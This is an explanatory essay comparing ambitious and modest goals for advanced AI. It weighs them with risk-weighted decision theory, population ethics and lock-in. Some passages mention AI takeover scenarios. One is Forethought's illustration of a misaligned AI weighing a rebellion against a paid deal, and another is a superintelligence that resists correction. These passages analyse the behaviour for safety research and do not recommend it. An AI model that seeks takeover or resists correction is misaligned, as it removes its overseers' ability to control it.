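# Ambitious or modest goals for advanced AI: which is the riskier choice?

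## What are the two kinds of target, and what futures can each lead to?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of it studies how to give a system a goal and how to check that the system has it. Which goal to choose is a separate question. It becomes pressing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and with superintelligence, which would do that work far better than any person. Systems that capable could determine the world's future for a very long time.

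An ambitious target for advanced AI aims to realise most of what is valuable, for example by having the AI learn human values in full and act on them. A modest target aims for much less, such as having the AI carry out bounded tasks that people have authorised, or help set up a decent settlement that nobody tries to perfect. People usually call the modest target the safe one. Whether they are right depends on which futures each target can produce and on what "safe" means.

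### One design for each target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, proposed the best-known design for the ambitious target, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes a superintelligence that would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly. People already extrapolate each other's volition in everyday life. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because you have worked out that she would ask for it if she could see inside. "Coherent" means that the AI would act only on wishes that most people would share after this extrapolation. It would act on the wish not to be killed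 by the AI, which nearly everyone would share, but not on preferences about pizza toppings, on which people might never agree.

CEV therefore doesn't specify what a utopia would look like. It is ambitious because the AI acts on its own, on an open-ended mission, guided by a full account of what people value. According to Arbital, even phrases like "know more" or "extrapolate a human" are hard to define, so developers would probably have to build a system that learns goals, teach it to follow instructions as people mean them, and then instruct it to carry out CEV. Arbital thinks anyone would be unlikely to get all this right in the first smarter-than-human AI, and suggests CEV for a project's second one.

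Arbital recommends a task-based AGI as the first AGI, and this is also the clearest design for the modest target. *Task AGI* defines it as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Curing a particular cancer could be such an order, but making the world as healthy as possible could not, because more effort would always improve health a little further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an order-following system a genie. He calls an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, as a CEV system would, a sovereign.

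A genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users for clarification before and during a task, provided it notices that an order is ambiguous. Its makers can try to limit its power to what the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. An adequate description of "cure cancer" (without killing the patients or causing other side effects) is hard to write, but may be simpler than a description of everything that matters. *Task AGI* claims only a small gain, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie is also a very powerful tool that obeys whoever commands it, so people will be tempted to abuse it for as long as it runs. With a sovereign, that temptation exists chiefly while it is being built.

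Many designs lie between these two, and Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, treats the difference as a spectrum. At one end, an AI learns a person's long-term preferences so thoroughly that it could keep pursuing them after she died or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. At the other end, the AI learns that the person wants to book an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps her do it. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes another design near the modest end, in which systems work within a domain and people can reliably reason about their possible effects.

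### Five outcomes

A target is the goal people give an AI, and a future is what happens afterwards. The choice of target does not by itself determine the future. Developers who aim at CEV might fail and kill everyone. Christiano points out that a narrow assistant could help people stay in control of their AI systems, gather resources and better understand what they want, and they might then find their own way to a great future. (He also doubts that narrow assistance is enough in the long run, since a clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans.) Five outcomes matter for the comparison.

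The best of these futures is a *near-best future*. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, defines this as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity.

A *mediocre settlement* is a lasting future that avoids catastrophe but falls far short of near-best, though life in it might be much better than life today. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people at any one time are free to live as they like on a restored Earth, without war and with minimal animal suffering. They argue that even this world could have a moral flaw serious enough to lose a significant fraction of the achievable value. A moral view is fussy if few achievable futures come close to the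 best on that view, and easygoing if many do.

*Extinction* needs little explanation. It serves as the zero point of the scale, with nothing gained and nothing suffered afterwards.

A *suffering-filled future* lies below zero because it contains suffering on such a vast scale that it is worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. That definition is wider than "worse than extinction". In a large enough population, a small fraction of miserable lives would satisfy it, and a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might still prefer such a world to an empty one. Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish a graver case by counting each mostly happy life as +1, each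 mostly unhappy life as −1 and non-existence as 0. If the sum over everyone who will ever live is negative, then on this simple count it would have been better had nobody lived.

Finally, in a *later collapse*, a settlement that had seemed secure is ruined. The value of this future depends on how much good the settlement did beforehand and on what the ruin is like.

### Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe

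In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as one that either destroys intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. He sorted these catastrophes into four classes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. Technological maturity is the point at which a civilisation has roughly all the technological capability it could ever get. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before that point. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never gets there. In *flawed realisation*, it gets there in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In *subsequent ruination*, it gets there with good prospects and then loses them for ever.

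A modest target can lead to permanent stagnation or flawed realisation even if nothing malfunctions. If the settlement halts risky technology for the sake of safety and never resumes it, humanity has stagnated. If it develops every technology but uses them for only a small fraction of the good they could do, humanity has realised its potential in a flawed way. Bostrom's definition of flawed realisation, though, requires the outcome to be "dismally and irremediably" flawed. A settlement with half the value of a near-best future may not be dismal, while one with a twentieth of it surely counts as a drastic loss. Here is one possible route from each target to each outcome, with the class it would fall under.

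| Outcome | From an ambitious target | From a modest target | Bostrom's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | The AI learns human values correctly and acts on them | People stay in control and work towards it themselves | None |
| Mediocre settlement | The AI acts on an incomplete account of value | The settlement works as planned and nobody improves it | Permanent stagnation or flawed realisation, if the loss is large enough |
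| Extinction | The AI pursues a goal that leaves no room for people | Users misuse the AI, or someone else builds a dangerous one | Human extinction |
| Suffering-filled future | The AI's goals are a near miss: almost, but not quite, the intended ones | Cruel or warring users command the AI | Flawed realisation |
| Later collapse | The AI's goals drift after a long success | The settlement's safeguards fail after a long calm | Subsequent ruination, if the settlement had reached technological maturity |

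The classes group outcomes by how humanity loses its potential, so they are a poor guide to how bad the result is. Flawed realisation, for example, covers both a pleasant world that falls short of its potential and a hellish one. Sotala and Gloor make a similar complaint about a chart in Bostrom's paper. It includes a "hellish" grade of severity but lists no concrete outcome under it, and they take this to imply that extinction is the worst that can happen.

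### Lock-in

Several of these outcomes are permanent because of lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or the distribution of power can no longer be changed in practice. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains that the term is awkward because it suggests nobody could change course, while in some of the central cases the people in power could do so at any time but never will. Forethought prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The feature may keep changing, but within a narrower range.

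Little in history has been so durable, partly because rulers die and cannot fix the values of their successors. AGI could remove that limit. Forethought imagines a dominant world power that wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it, then gives the AGI authority over the police and armed forces, which by now consist of machines. The power stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all, and occasionally reloads the original to check that the working versions have not drifted. Governments could also entrench values more gently, for instance by designing new minds that approve of the regime from the start, so that nobody ever wants to rebel.

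These steps could protect a good constitution or a bad one, so the future they preserve could be near-best, mediocre or monstrous. A modest target doesn't have to involve lock-in, because a task-based AGI that finishes its work and stops may leave every later choice open.

### Variance, downside risk and attitudes to risk

A running example with invented numbers helps show what "risky" can mean. In it, a near-best future is worth 100, a mediocre settlement 50 and extinction 0. The ambitious option has a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. The modest option has a 90% chance of a mediocre settlement and a 10% chance of extinction. Weighted by probability, the average value is 60 for the ambitious option and 45 for the modest one.

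Variance measures how widely the outcomes spread around their average. It is 2,400 for the ambitious option and 225 for the modest one (standard deviations of about 49 and 15 points). Downside risk is the chance of a very bad outcome, here 40% for the ambitious option and 10% for the modest one. Both measures favour the modest option, but one can change without the other. If the near-best future were worth 200 instead of 100, the ambitious option's variance would quadruple while its chance of extinction stayed at 40%. If extinction were certain, the variance would be zero and the downside risk would be 100%.

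The chooser's attitude to risk is different again, because it isn't a property of the options. Two people who agree about every fact can still choose differently between $40 for certain and a gamble with an even chance of $100 or nothing, which pays $50 on average. The one who takes the $40 is risk-averse. In the running example, a risk-neutral chooser, who goes by the average alone, picks the ambitious option, and a sufficiently risk-averse one picks the modest option.

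This attitude to risk is easy to confuse with the value of the outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value using gambles: a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if an even gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. On that definition, a settlement is worth 50 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as the gamble. Suppose someone compares the futures directly and judges the near-best one four times as good as the settlement, which makes the settlement worth 25. She still ranks the certain settlement equal to the gamble, because she thinks risk makes a prospect worse. The definition then gives the settlement a value of 50. If she also marks the ambitious option down for being risky, she counts her caution twice. The 100, 50 and 0 in the running example must therefore stand for how good the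 futures are before any caution about risk.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) concerns the risk aversion of AI systems themselves, rather than that of the people choosing a target. It recommends training AIs so that each further unit of money or computing power matters less to them than the last. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would then have reason to accept a small reliable wage instead of gambling on a takeover. In Forethought's illustration, an AI puts its chance of a successful rebellion at 50% and the chance that humans honour their promise of payment at 51%. With the degree of risk aversion assumed there, a payment worth about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. This safeguard against rebellion does not settle how much risk people should accept with the future of the world. A government could use risk-averse AIs or do without them, whether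 it is very cautious or willing to gamble on a near-best future.

### The ordinary picture

Arbital advises building a task-based AGI first because CEV is so difficult, but it treats that system as a stage on the way to something better. The advice only partly fits the usual view that the ambitious target is the gamble and the modest target is the safe choice. Calling a modest settlement safe as a final destination is a stronger claim, and it rests on three assumptions.

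One assumption is that extinction is the worst outcome. This is built into the running example, because none of its numbers are below zero. If futures full of suffering are possible, a cautious chooser also needs to know which target makes them more likely, and can't work that out from the chance of extinction alone.

Another assumption is that a mediocre settlement is worth a good deal. Fifty is generous, because it is close to half the value of the best feasible future, the point at which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly-great". If the settlement were worth 5, the modest option would carry a 90% chance of losing nearly everything that the ambitious option might win.

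The example also assumes that the settlement lasts, since it counts the full value of 50 in nine cases out of ten. A settlement that collapsed after a few centuries might deliver only a small part of that value, and it would not have prevented the ruin that people chose it to avoid.

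## If extinction is the worst outcome, is the modest target the safer choice?

Suppose the ordinary picture is right that nothing is worse than extinction, that a mediocre settlement is worth half as much as a near-best future, and that the settlement lasts. Even then, a cautious person should prefer the modest option only if she is quite strongly averse to risk and aiming lower makes extinction much less likely.

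### Expected value and the birdwatcher

Expected value, the average value of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 60 for the ambitious option and 45 for the modest one. Someone who goes by expected value would choose the ambitious option even if the modest one carried no risk of extinction, because a guaranteed settlement is worth only 50.

Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should maximise expected utility, where utility is the value of an outcome. Some philosophers think this leaves too little room for caution. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines a birdwatcher called Sheila who must choose between two nature reserves. At one she is sure to see 49 new species. At the other she will see 100 if the winter migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks these equally likely. The gamble has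 an expected value of 50 species, one more than the safe reserve. Pettigrew thinks Sheila can rationally take the 49 to avoid the risk of seeing nothing.

People often explain caution by diminishing returns, since a second million dollars improves your life less than the first. Pettigrew rules out this explanation by stipulating that every new bird species Sheila sees gives her the same pleasure. If her choice is rational, then what she should do depends on more than how good and how likely the outcomes are.

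### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak built a theory around this idea, called risk-weighted expected utility (REU). It adds a third ingredient, a risk function R, which describes how far a person will trade value in bad scenarios against value in good ones. The calculation goes like this:

1. Put the possible outcomes in order from worst to best.
2. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the option delivers at least that much whatever happens.
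3. Take the improvement from the worst outcome to the next one up, multiply it by R(the probability of doing at least that well), and add it.
4. Do the same for each further step up to the best outcome.

For m outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₘ, this gives

REU = u₁ + R(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + R(Pₘ) × (uₘ − uₘ₋₁)

where P₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the second-worst, P₃ the probability of one at least as good as the third-worst, and so on. The function R must turn 0 into 0 and 1 into 1, and must never fall as the probability rises. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², a 90% chance counts as 0.81, a 50% chance as 0.25 and a 10% chance as only 0.01. Improvements that come only with luck therefore count for less than their probability, and the person is risk-averse.

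Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, considers someone deciding whether to leave a dull, stable job for a start-up. His present job has utility 4 for certain. The start-up has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so by that measure he should leave, though only by a narrow margin. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) instead weights each possible gain by a function of its probability, here R(p) = p². At the start-up he is certain of at least 1, with an 80% chance of gaining at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a final 1. The REU is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so by this measure he should stay.

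For Sheila, the gamble's worst outcome is 0 and the only better one is 100, so its REU is R(0.5) × 100. With R(p) = p², that is 25, far below the safe reserve's 49. She would prefer the reserve even if she were much less cautious. A later version of Pettigrew's paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, notes that with R(p) = pⁿ, any exponent above 1.03 is enough.

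Buchak defends the third ingredient, the risk function, by arguing that knowing how good and how likely the outcomes are doesn't tell you how to combine them into one number. A probability-weighted average is one of several methods, and she sees no reason to favor it. She compares the risk function to a principle for sharing benefits among the people you might turn out to be. A risk-averse person gives priority to her possible future selves who do badly, much as someone concerned about inequality gives priority to the poor.

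### The running example under other rules

In the running example, the worst outcome of both options is extinction, worth 0, and each option has only one better outcome. With R(p) = p², the ambitious option scores 0.6² × 100 = 36 and the modest option scores 0.9² × 50 = 40.5, so the risk-averse chooser picks the modest option, as we would ordinarily expect.

A square-root utility also favors the modest option. It leaves the probabilities unchanged and takes the square root of each value, so each further point of value adds less than the one before. Economists call such a utility function concave. The ambitious option scores 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 and the modest option 0.9 × 7.07 = 6.36. These are the square roots of 36 and 40.5, so the two rules must agree in this example.

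In other cases they can. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais to show how REU differs from expected utility. In a lottery with 100 tickets, one option pays $1 million whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 89, $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. Most people take the certain million. If tickets 1 to 89 are instead worthless under both options, the choice is between $1 million on tickets 90 to 100 and $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 with nothing on ticket 100. People then tend to choose the $5 million.

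Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, however concave her utility function. In each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under both options, so she should ignore them, a rule philosophers call the Sure-Thing Principle. The two choices are identical on the remaining eleven tickets. REU allows both preferences. If the prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and R(p) = p², the certain million scores 1 and its alternative 0.99, while the $5 million gamble scores 0.02 and its alternative 0.012.

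The two ways to justify caution also have different implications for the AI case. Taking the square root of the values implies that the settlement is worth about 71% of a near-best future instead of 50%, and anyone who believes that should have used 71 in the example from the start. Someone who uses REU can agree that the settlement is worth exactly half and still refuse to gamble it.

Maximin, a more cautious rule, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however improbable that outcome is. In the running example the options tie, because both can end in extinction. They would still tie if the modest option's chance of extinction were one in a billion, so maximin can't rank the options when all of them carry some risk of the worst outcome. Buchak treats maximin as the limiting case of risk aversion, in which a benefit counts for nothing unless it is certain. Short of that limit,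 greater caution helps the modest option. With R(p) = p¹⁰, the modest option scores about 17 and the ambitious one about 0.6.

### How much lower must the extinction risk be?

The modest option's lead of 40.5 to 36 depends on its extinction risk being 10% while the ambitious option's is 40%. If the modest option's risk is x and everything else stays the same, its REU with R(p) = p² is 50 × (1 − x)², which falls to 36 when x is about 15%. Above that, the same risk-averse person prefers the ambitious option, because the modest option's lower extinction risk no longer makes up for its smaller prize.

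This break-even point depends on the degree of risk aversion. To illustrate the exponents, the second column of the table shows the guaranteed number of species that Sheila would consider as good as her even chance of 100 or none.

| Exponent n in R(p) = pⁿ | Sheila's certain equivalent | Ambitious | Modest | Extinction risk at which Modest draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 50 species | 60.0 | 45.0 | None: it trails even at zero risk |
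| 1.5 | 35 species | 46.5 | 42.7 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 species | 36.0 | 40.5 | 15% |
| 2.585 | 17 species | 26.7 | 38.1 | 22% |

In the row for 1.5, the chooser still takes the ambitious option despite a 40% risk of extinction, which fits poorly with the ordinary picture. She switches to the modest option only when the exponent passes about 1.7. Pettigrew calls an exponent of 1.5 a moderate degree of risk aversion, and uses it to argue that some cautious people should prefer extinction to a future that might be miserable.

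The choice depends on the ratio between the two options' chances of survival. With R(p) = p² and a settlement worth half the near-best future, the modest option is better only if its chance of avoiding extinction is more than 1.41 times that of the ambitious option. In the running example, the chances are 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.5, which is just enough. But because no chance of survival can exceed 100%, if the ambitious option has less than a 29% risk of extinction, the modest option is worse even if it has no risk of extinction.

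This supposedly cautious person would accept up to a 29% chance that everyone dies rather than settle for a guaranteed mediocre future. At an exponent of 2.585, she would still accept about 24%. Many readers will find this reckless. They can adopt even greater risk aversion, or decide that a decent, lasting settlement must be worth more than half as much as the best future anyone could hope for.

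### Easier to build, harder to defend

The argument that the modest target reduces the risk of extinction enough to be the safer choice starts with Arbital's point that a bounded task may be easier to specify than everything people value. Mistakes may also do less damage. An AI that misinterprets an instruction has only the resources for that instruction, and if its makers have succeeded in limiting its powers, they can find the mistake and write the next instruction better. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong account of human values would apply its mistake to the whole world, and might not let anyone correct it.

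This is a good reason to expect the modest option's risk to be lower, but it gives little indication of how much lower. In the running example, extinction is a quarter as likely under the modest target, whereas Arbital claimed only a small gain. If a bounded superintelligence is nearly as hard to build safely as an unbounded one, its risk might be 30%, compared with 40% for the unbounded one. The ambitious option would then win at every exponent in the table, including the last, where the scores would be 26.7 and 19.9.

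The case against the modest target is that building a bounded system doesn't stop other developers from building unbounded ones, which could kill everyone, including people living contentedly in a modest settlement. An ambitious system that worked as its makers hoped could presumably stop dangerous rivals without being told to, while a bounded system would act against them only if someone ordered it to. Developers who hold their systems back may also fall behind those who don't.

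In the running example, even a small exposure of this kind is enough to change the result. Suppose the 10% covers only the dangers of the modest system itself, and a rival's AI then has a further 6% chance of causing extinction. The chance of survival falls from 90% to just under 85%, and with R(p) = p² the modest option is no longer better. Ten rival projects, each with an independent 0.6% chance of causing extinction, would also be enough to change the result.

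Rivals also threaten the ambitious project until it succeeds, which may take longer because it is harder. A danger that affected both options equally wouldn't change their ranking. If rivals had a 20% chance of causing extinction whichever target people chose, the scores would fall to 23.0 for the ambitious option and 25.9 for the modest one, and the ratio between them would stay the same. The objection therefore holds only if the modest target leaves people more exposed to rivals than the ambitious one.

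Defenders of the modest target can reply that people could order a bounded system to help with defence, for instance by finding security flaws or monitoring large computing facilities. Such limited orders may be enough if rivals are few and easy to find. But better defence requires a less modest system, and "make sure that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI" isn't a bounded task in Arbital's sense because it has no natural stopping point.

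The risk of the modest target depends heavily on who adopts it. If all the leading developers did so together under an enforceable agreement, most of the exposure would go away and the lower risk in the example would be easier to believe. A single developer with close competitors can't assume they will do the same. For that developer, the 10% seems to cover only the risk from the system itself, but the calculation should use the risk to the world once the system exists.

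### Caution on behalf of other people

The table also doesn't settle which exponent to use. Whoever chooses a target for advanced AI chooses for billions of other people and everyone who might live after them, so it seems wrong for her to rely on her own taste for risk.

Buchak considers the question through a smaller case. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and, as far as you can tell, is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice wouldn't help a spasm, so he would stay in moderate pain, but it would reduce the pain of a pulled muscle to mild. He could reasonably choose either treatment for himself. Buchak thinks you should apply ice, because you shouldn't subject someone to a risk when you aren't sure he would take it.

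Other preferences work differently. If you are buying him ice cream and don't know which flavour he likes, it helps to learn that most people like chocolate. Learning that most people would take the risk with the heat doesn't help in the same way if you know that a sizeable minority would refuse. Buchak concludes that when you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you know, you should use his attitude, and if you don't know it, you should use the most risk-averse reasonable attitude. She calls this the Risk Principle.

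"Reasonable" excludes some consistent attitudes. A person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may not contradict herself, but she gives the worst case too much weight. Buchak explains why the default lies between neutrality and maximin by asking what you could say afterwards to the person you chose for. If he ends up worse off than he would have been under the other choice, you owe him a justification, and it must be stronger the worse his situation is. If you put heat on a man's pulled muscle and he is now in agony, "It might have been a spasm" is a poor justification, which rules out neutrality. But you also owe some explanation to a man with a spasm who got ice and no relief, and a follower of maximin would give his loss no weight.

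According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks it isn't unreasonable to care about the worse half of the outcomes five times as much as the better half, but that this is close to the most caution reason allows. That weighting means R(0.5) = 1/6, which a function of the form pⁿ gives when n is about 2.585, the last row of the table. In that row, the modest option scores 38.1 and the ambitious one 26.7, and the modest option stays ahead until its extinction risk reaches about 22%. Buchak has also argued that decisions which mainly affect future people call for a very risk-averse choice, since nobody knows what risks those people would accept. If she is right, the modest target's lead is much larger than the calculation with p² suggests.

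Pettigrew agrees that other people's caution deserves extra weight, but he doesn't think it should decide the matter. He describes a roped party of eight climbers whose leader must choose, without consulting them, between a dangerous route to the summit and a safe descent. Five would choose the summit and three the descent, but he thinks she should take them down. Buchak's principle, however, seems far too strict, because it would forbid you to take a risk for someone even if there were only a one in a million chance that they would object. A government, for example, may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens think them too dangerous.

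Pettigrew therefore proposes that whoever chooses for a group should average its members' risk functions, giving more weight to the cautious ones. Suppose everyone's risk function is either p or p². In the running example, the modest option then wins only if the people with p² get more than 77% of the total weight. He cites evidence that most people are risk-averse, and the extra weight would raise their share, so they might exceed 77%.

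Buchak and Pettigrew both face a problem about groups. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel objects that Buchak's approach can lead to choices that everyone concerned would reject. Pettigrew gives a simple case of this kind in his later version. Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly risk-averse, with R(p) = p^1.4. Under option A, Ann gains 12 units of welfare if a coin lands heads and loses 8 if it lands tails, while Bob gets 0. Under option B, Bob faces that gamble and Ann gets 1 for certain. Both prefer A, but total welfare is one unit higher under B however the coin lands, so anyone who maximises total welfare picks B. Pettigrew replies that REU isn't to blame, since someone who maximised expected total welfare would also pick B.

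Mogensen draws a different conclusion from a similar case. If the point of caution is to respect other people's attitudes, we should first work out how good the gamble is for each person, judged by her own attitudes, and only then add up the results. That favours A. But this method fails when the choice affects who exists. The future inhabitants of a mediocre settlement would never be born if humanity died out, so they have no level of welfare in that outcome, and we can't calculate how good the gamble is for them. Mogensen concludes that respect for others' attitudes may be irrelevant to decisions about the long-run future.

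This weakens the case for using Buchak's high exponent in the AI example. The objection doesn't apply to people alive today, who have something to lose under either option and whose attitudes to risk we could find out. In a conference talk in July, Buchak (2026) defended a close link between taking risks for another person and distributing benefits among many.

### The dominated series of choices

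Other critics reject REU itself, and if they are right, nobody should use any exponent except 1. Briggs (2020) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that someone who follows REU can adopt a dominated strategy, one that turns out worse than another available strategy whatever happens.

For example, suppose Sheila chooses on Monday between the two reserves for a trip on Wednesday, and on Tuesday between two more for a trip on Thursday. One of Thursday's reserves again offers 49 new species for certain. The other offers 100 if the migration *has* started and none if it hasn't, the reverse of Wednesday's gamble. If she considers each choice separately, she picks the certain option both times and sees 98 species. If she had gambled both times, exactly one gamble would have succeeded, and she would have seen 100 for certain.

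Pettigrew's reply depends on what the chooser knows on Monday. If she doesn't know that Tuesday's choice is coming, her bad result is little evidence that she is irrational. People who maximise expected utility can also make two bets that together are sure to lose money, if new evidence changes their beliefs between them, and nobody calls them irrational for it. If she does know, she can work out that after playing safe on Monday she would play safe again on Tuesday, for a total of 98. After gambling on Monday she would gamble again on Tuesday, because only a second gamble would guarantee her a total of 100. Her choice on Monday is therefore between 98 and 100, so she gambles.

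The reply successfully defends Sheila, but it requires her to consider everything she expects to decide later instead of judging each decision by itself. Buchak responded to Briggs, and to Pettigrew, who had once argued that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. She maintained that REU is rational but granted that their arguments show some of its drawbacks.

Sheila's trick hardly applies to choosing an AI target. It works because her second gamble pays off exactly when her first one fails, and after extinction there is no second gamble. Luck also can't even out over many repetitions, as it does for someone who takes hundreds of small risks in a lifetime. A defender of REU can therefore say that caution makes most sense in decisions like this one. A critic who insists on expected utility will still choose the ambitious option, because its expected utility is 60 and the modest option's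 is 45. With the probabilities unchanged, she would switch only if the settlement were worth more than about 67.

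## How much is a permanently mediocre future worth?

The case for the modest option depends heavily on the settlement being worth 50, which we have only assumed so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that most futures in which humanity survives, including some that look marvellous, are worth far less than half as much as the best feasible one. They draw the uncomfortable conclusion that we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than a guarantee of one of these marvellous-looking futures. The ambitious option in the running example is the same gamble.

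### Flaws that nobody notices

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion free and happy people. They list mistakes that could deprive it of most of its value without making its people discontented. An easygoing liberal would say this world has nearly everything worth having, since people there live as they choose.

The most obvious mistake is staying in one solar system. A galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable, but nobody might notice the loss, because extra people on distant worlds do nothing for those already alive. Philosophers disagree about what makes one population better than another. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the best use of fixed resources may be to support an enormous number of moderately good lives, and a small population with superb lives would have almost none of that value. On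 a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, so a future of happy but very short lives could be worse than nothing.

Digital minds, if they exist, will probably far outnumber biological ones. If people own them like any other software, they may live much worse lives than they could have, and owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work. If they get full voting rights instead, their faster-growing population will soon outvote everyone else, which is a disaster if human values matter in some special way. Theories of wellbeing also conflict. A future full of machines in permanent bliss is close to ideal if only pleasure matters, but nearly worthless if a good life needs friendship, knowledge and freedom. If resources in other star systems go to whoever gets there first, a few people may end up with nearly everything, but dividing them equally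 would leave much of them with people who waste them.

In most of these cases, no cautious default is acceptable on all reasonable moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill even count caution among the dangers, since a society obsessed with avoiding moral error could become meddling and paranoid, and stifle the openness it needs to improve.

They support the list with history. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these practices as wrong. Today, environmentalists, socialists, religious conservatives and opponents of abortion all think the world contains a moral catastrophe, though they disagree about what it is. This is good evidence that serious flaws are common and easy to miss, but it doesn't show how much of a future's value one flaw destroys.

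### Multiplying instead of adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes their essay, gives six scores between 0 and 1: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would raise the product to 0.64. Similarly, constant pain can make a person's life go badly even if she has good friends, money and a career she loves.

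They also consider futures with five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average future then has a value of about 0.03. One that beats three quarters of the others reaches only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48. If we treat that as the best feasible future and call it 100, the future that beats three quarters of its rivals is worth 7. (Using the 99.99th percentile, as their definition requires, makes it about 5.)

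These numbers are low because the model multiplies the factors. If it averaged them, the six-factor world would score 78. The factors might also be correlated, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds probably thinks carefully about wellbeing too, and that would make high products more common. The model illustrates how a pleasant world could be worth 5 or 10, but it gives no reason to prefer those figures to 50.

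### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more systematically, looking at moral views by type. They define a view as fussy if, on that view, a mostly-great future would be very unlikely (under 1%, say) even if humanity survived. A mostly-great future is one with more than half the value of the best feasible future. In this definition, they assume that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. Fussiness therefore measures how rarely a civilisation would reach a mostly-great future without aiming for it. An AI built to aim for one might do much better.

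On *unbounded* views, value has no upper limit. The main kind is linear: twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation in all of those galaxies could fall far short, because the best uses of matter and energy may produce much more value than uses that are only good. Linear views are therefore demanding about both how many resources people use and what they use them for.

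*Bounded* views put a ceiling on value. They appeal to people who find linear views fanatical, since on a linear view a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a low ceiling usually doesn't make a great future easy to reach, though it seems to. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can only change the total by a tiny amount. A curve that flattens towards a ceiling is almost straight over such a small range, so the view is linear in practice.

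The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1, and x units of bad are worth the same amount below zero. A world with 5 units of good and none of bad scores 5/6, or 0.83. A world with 10 units of good and 1 of bad scores 0.9 if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, but only about 0.41 if we score good and bad separately and then add the scores.

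- If we value the goods and bads *separately* and then add the results, the mixed world scores 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, and is worse.
- If we combine them *jointly*, by subtracting first, it has 9 net units, scores 0.9, and is better.

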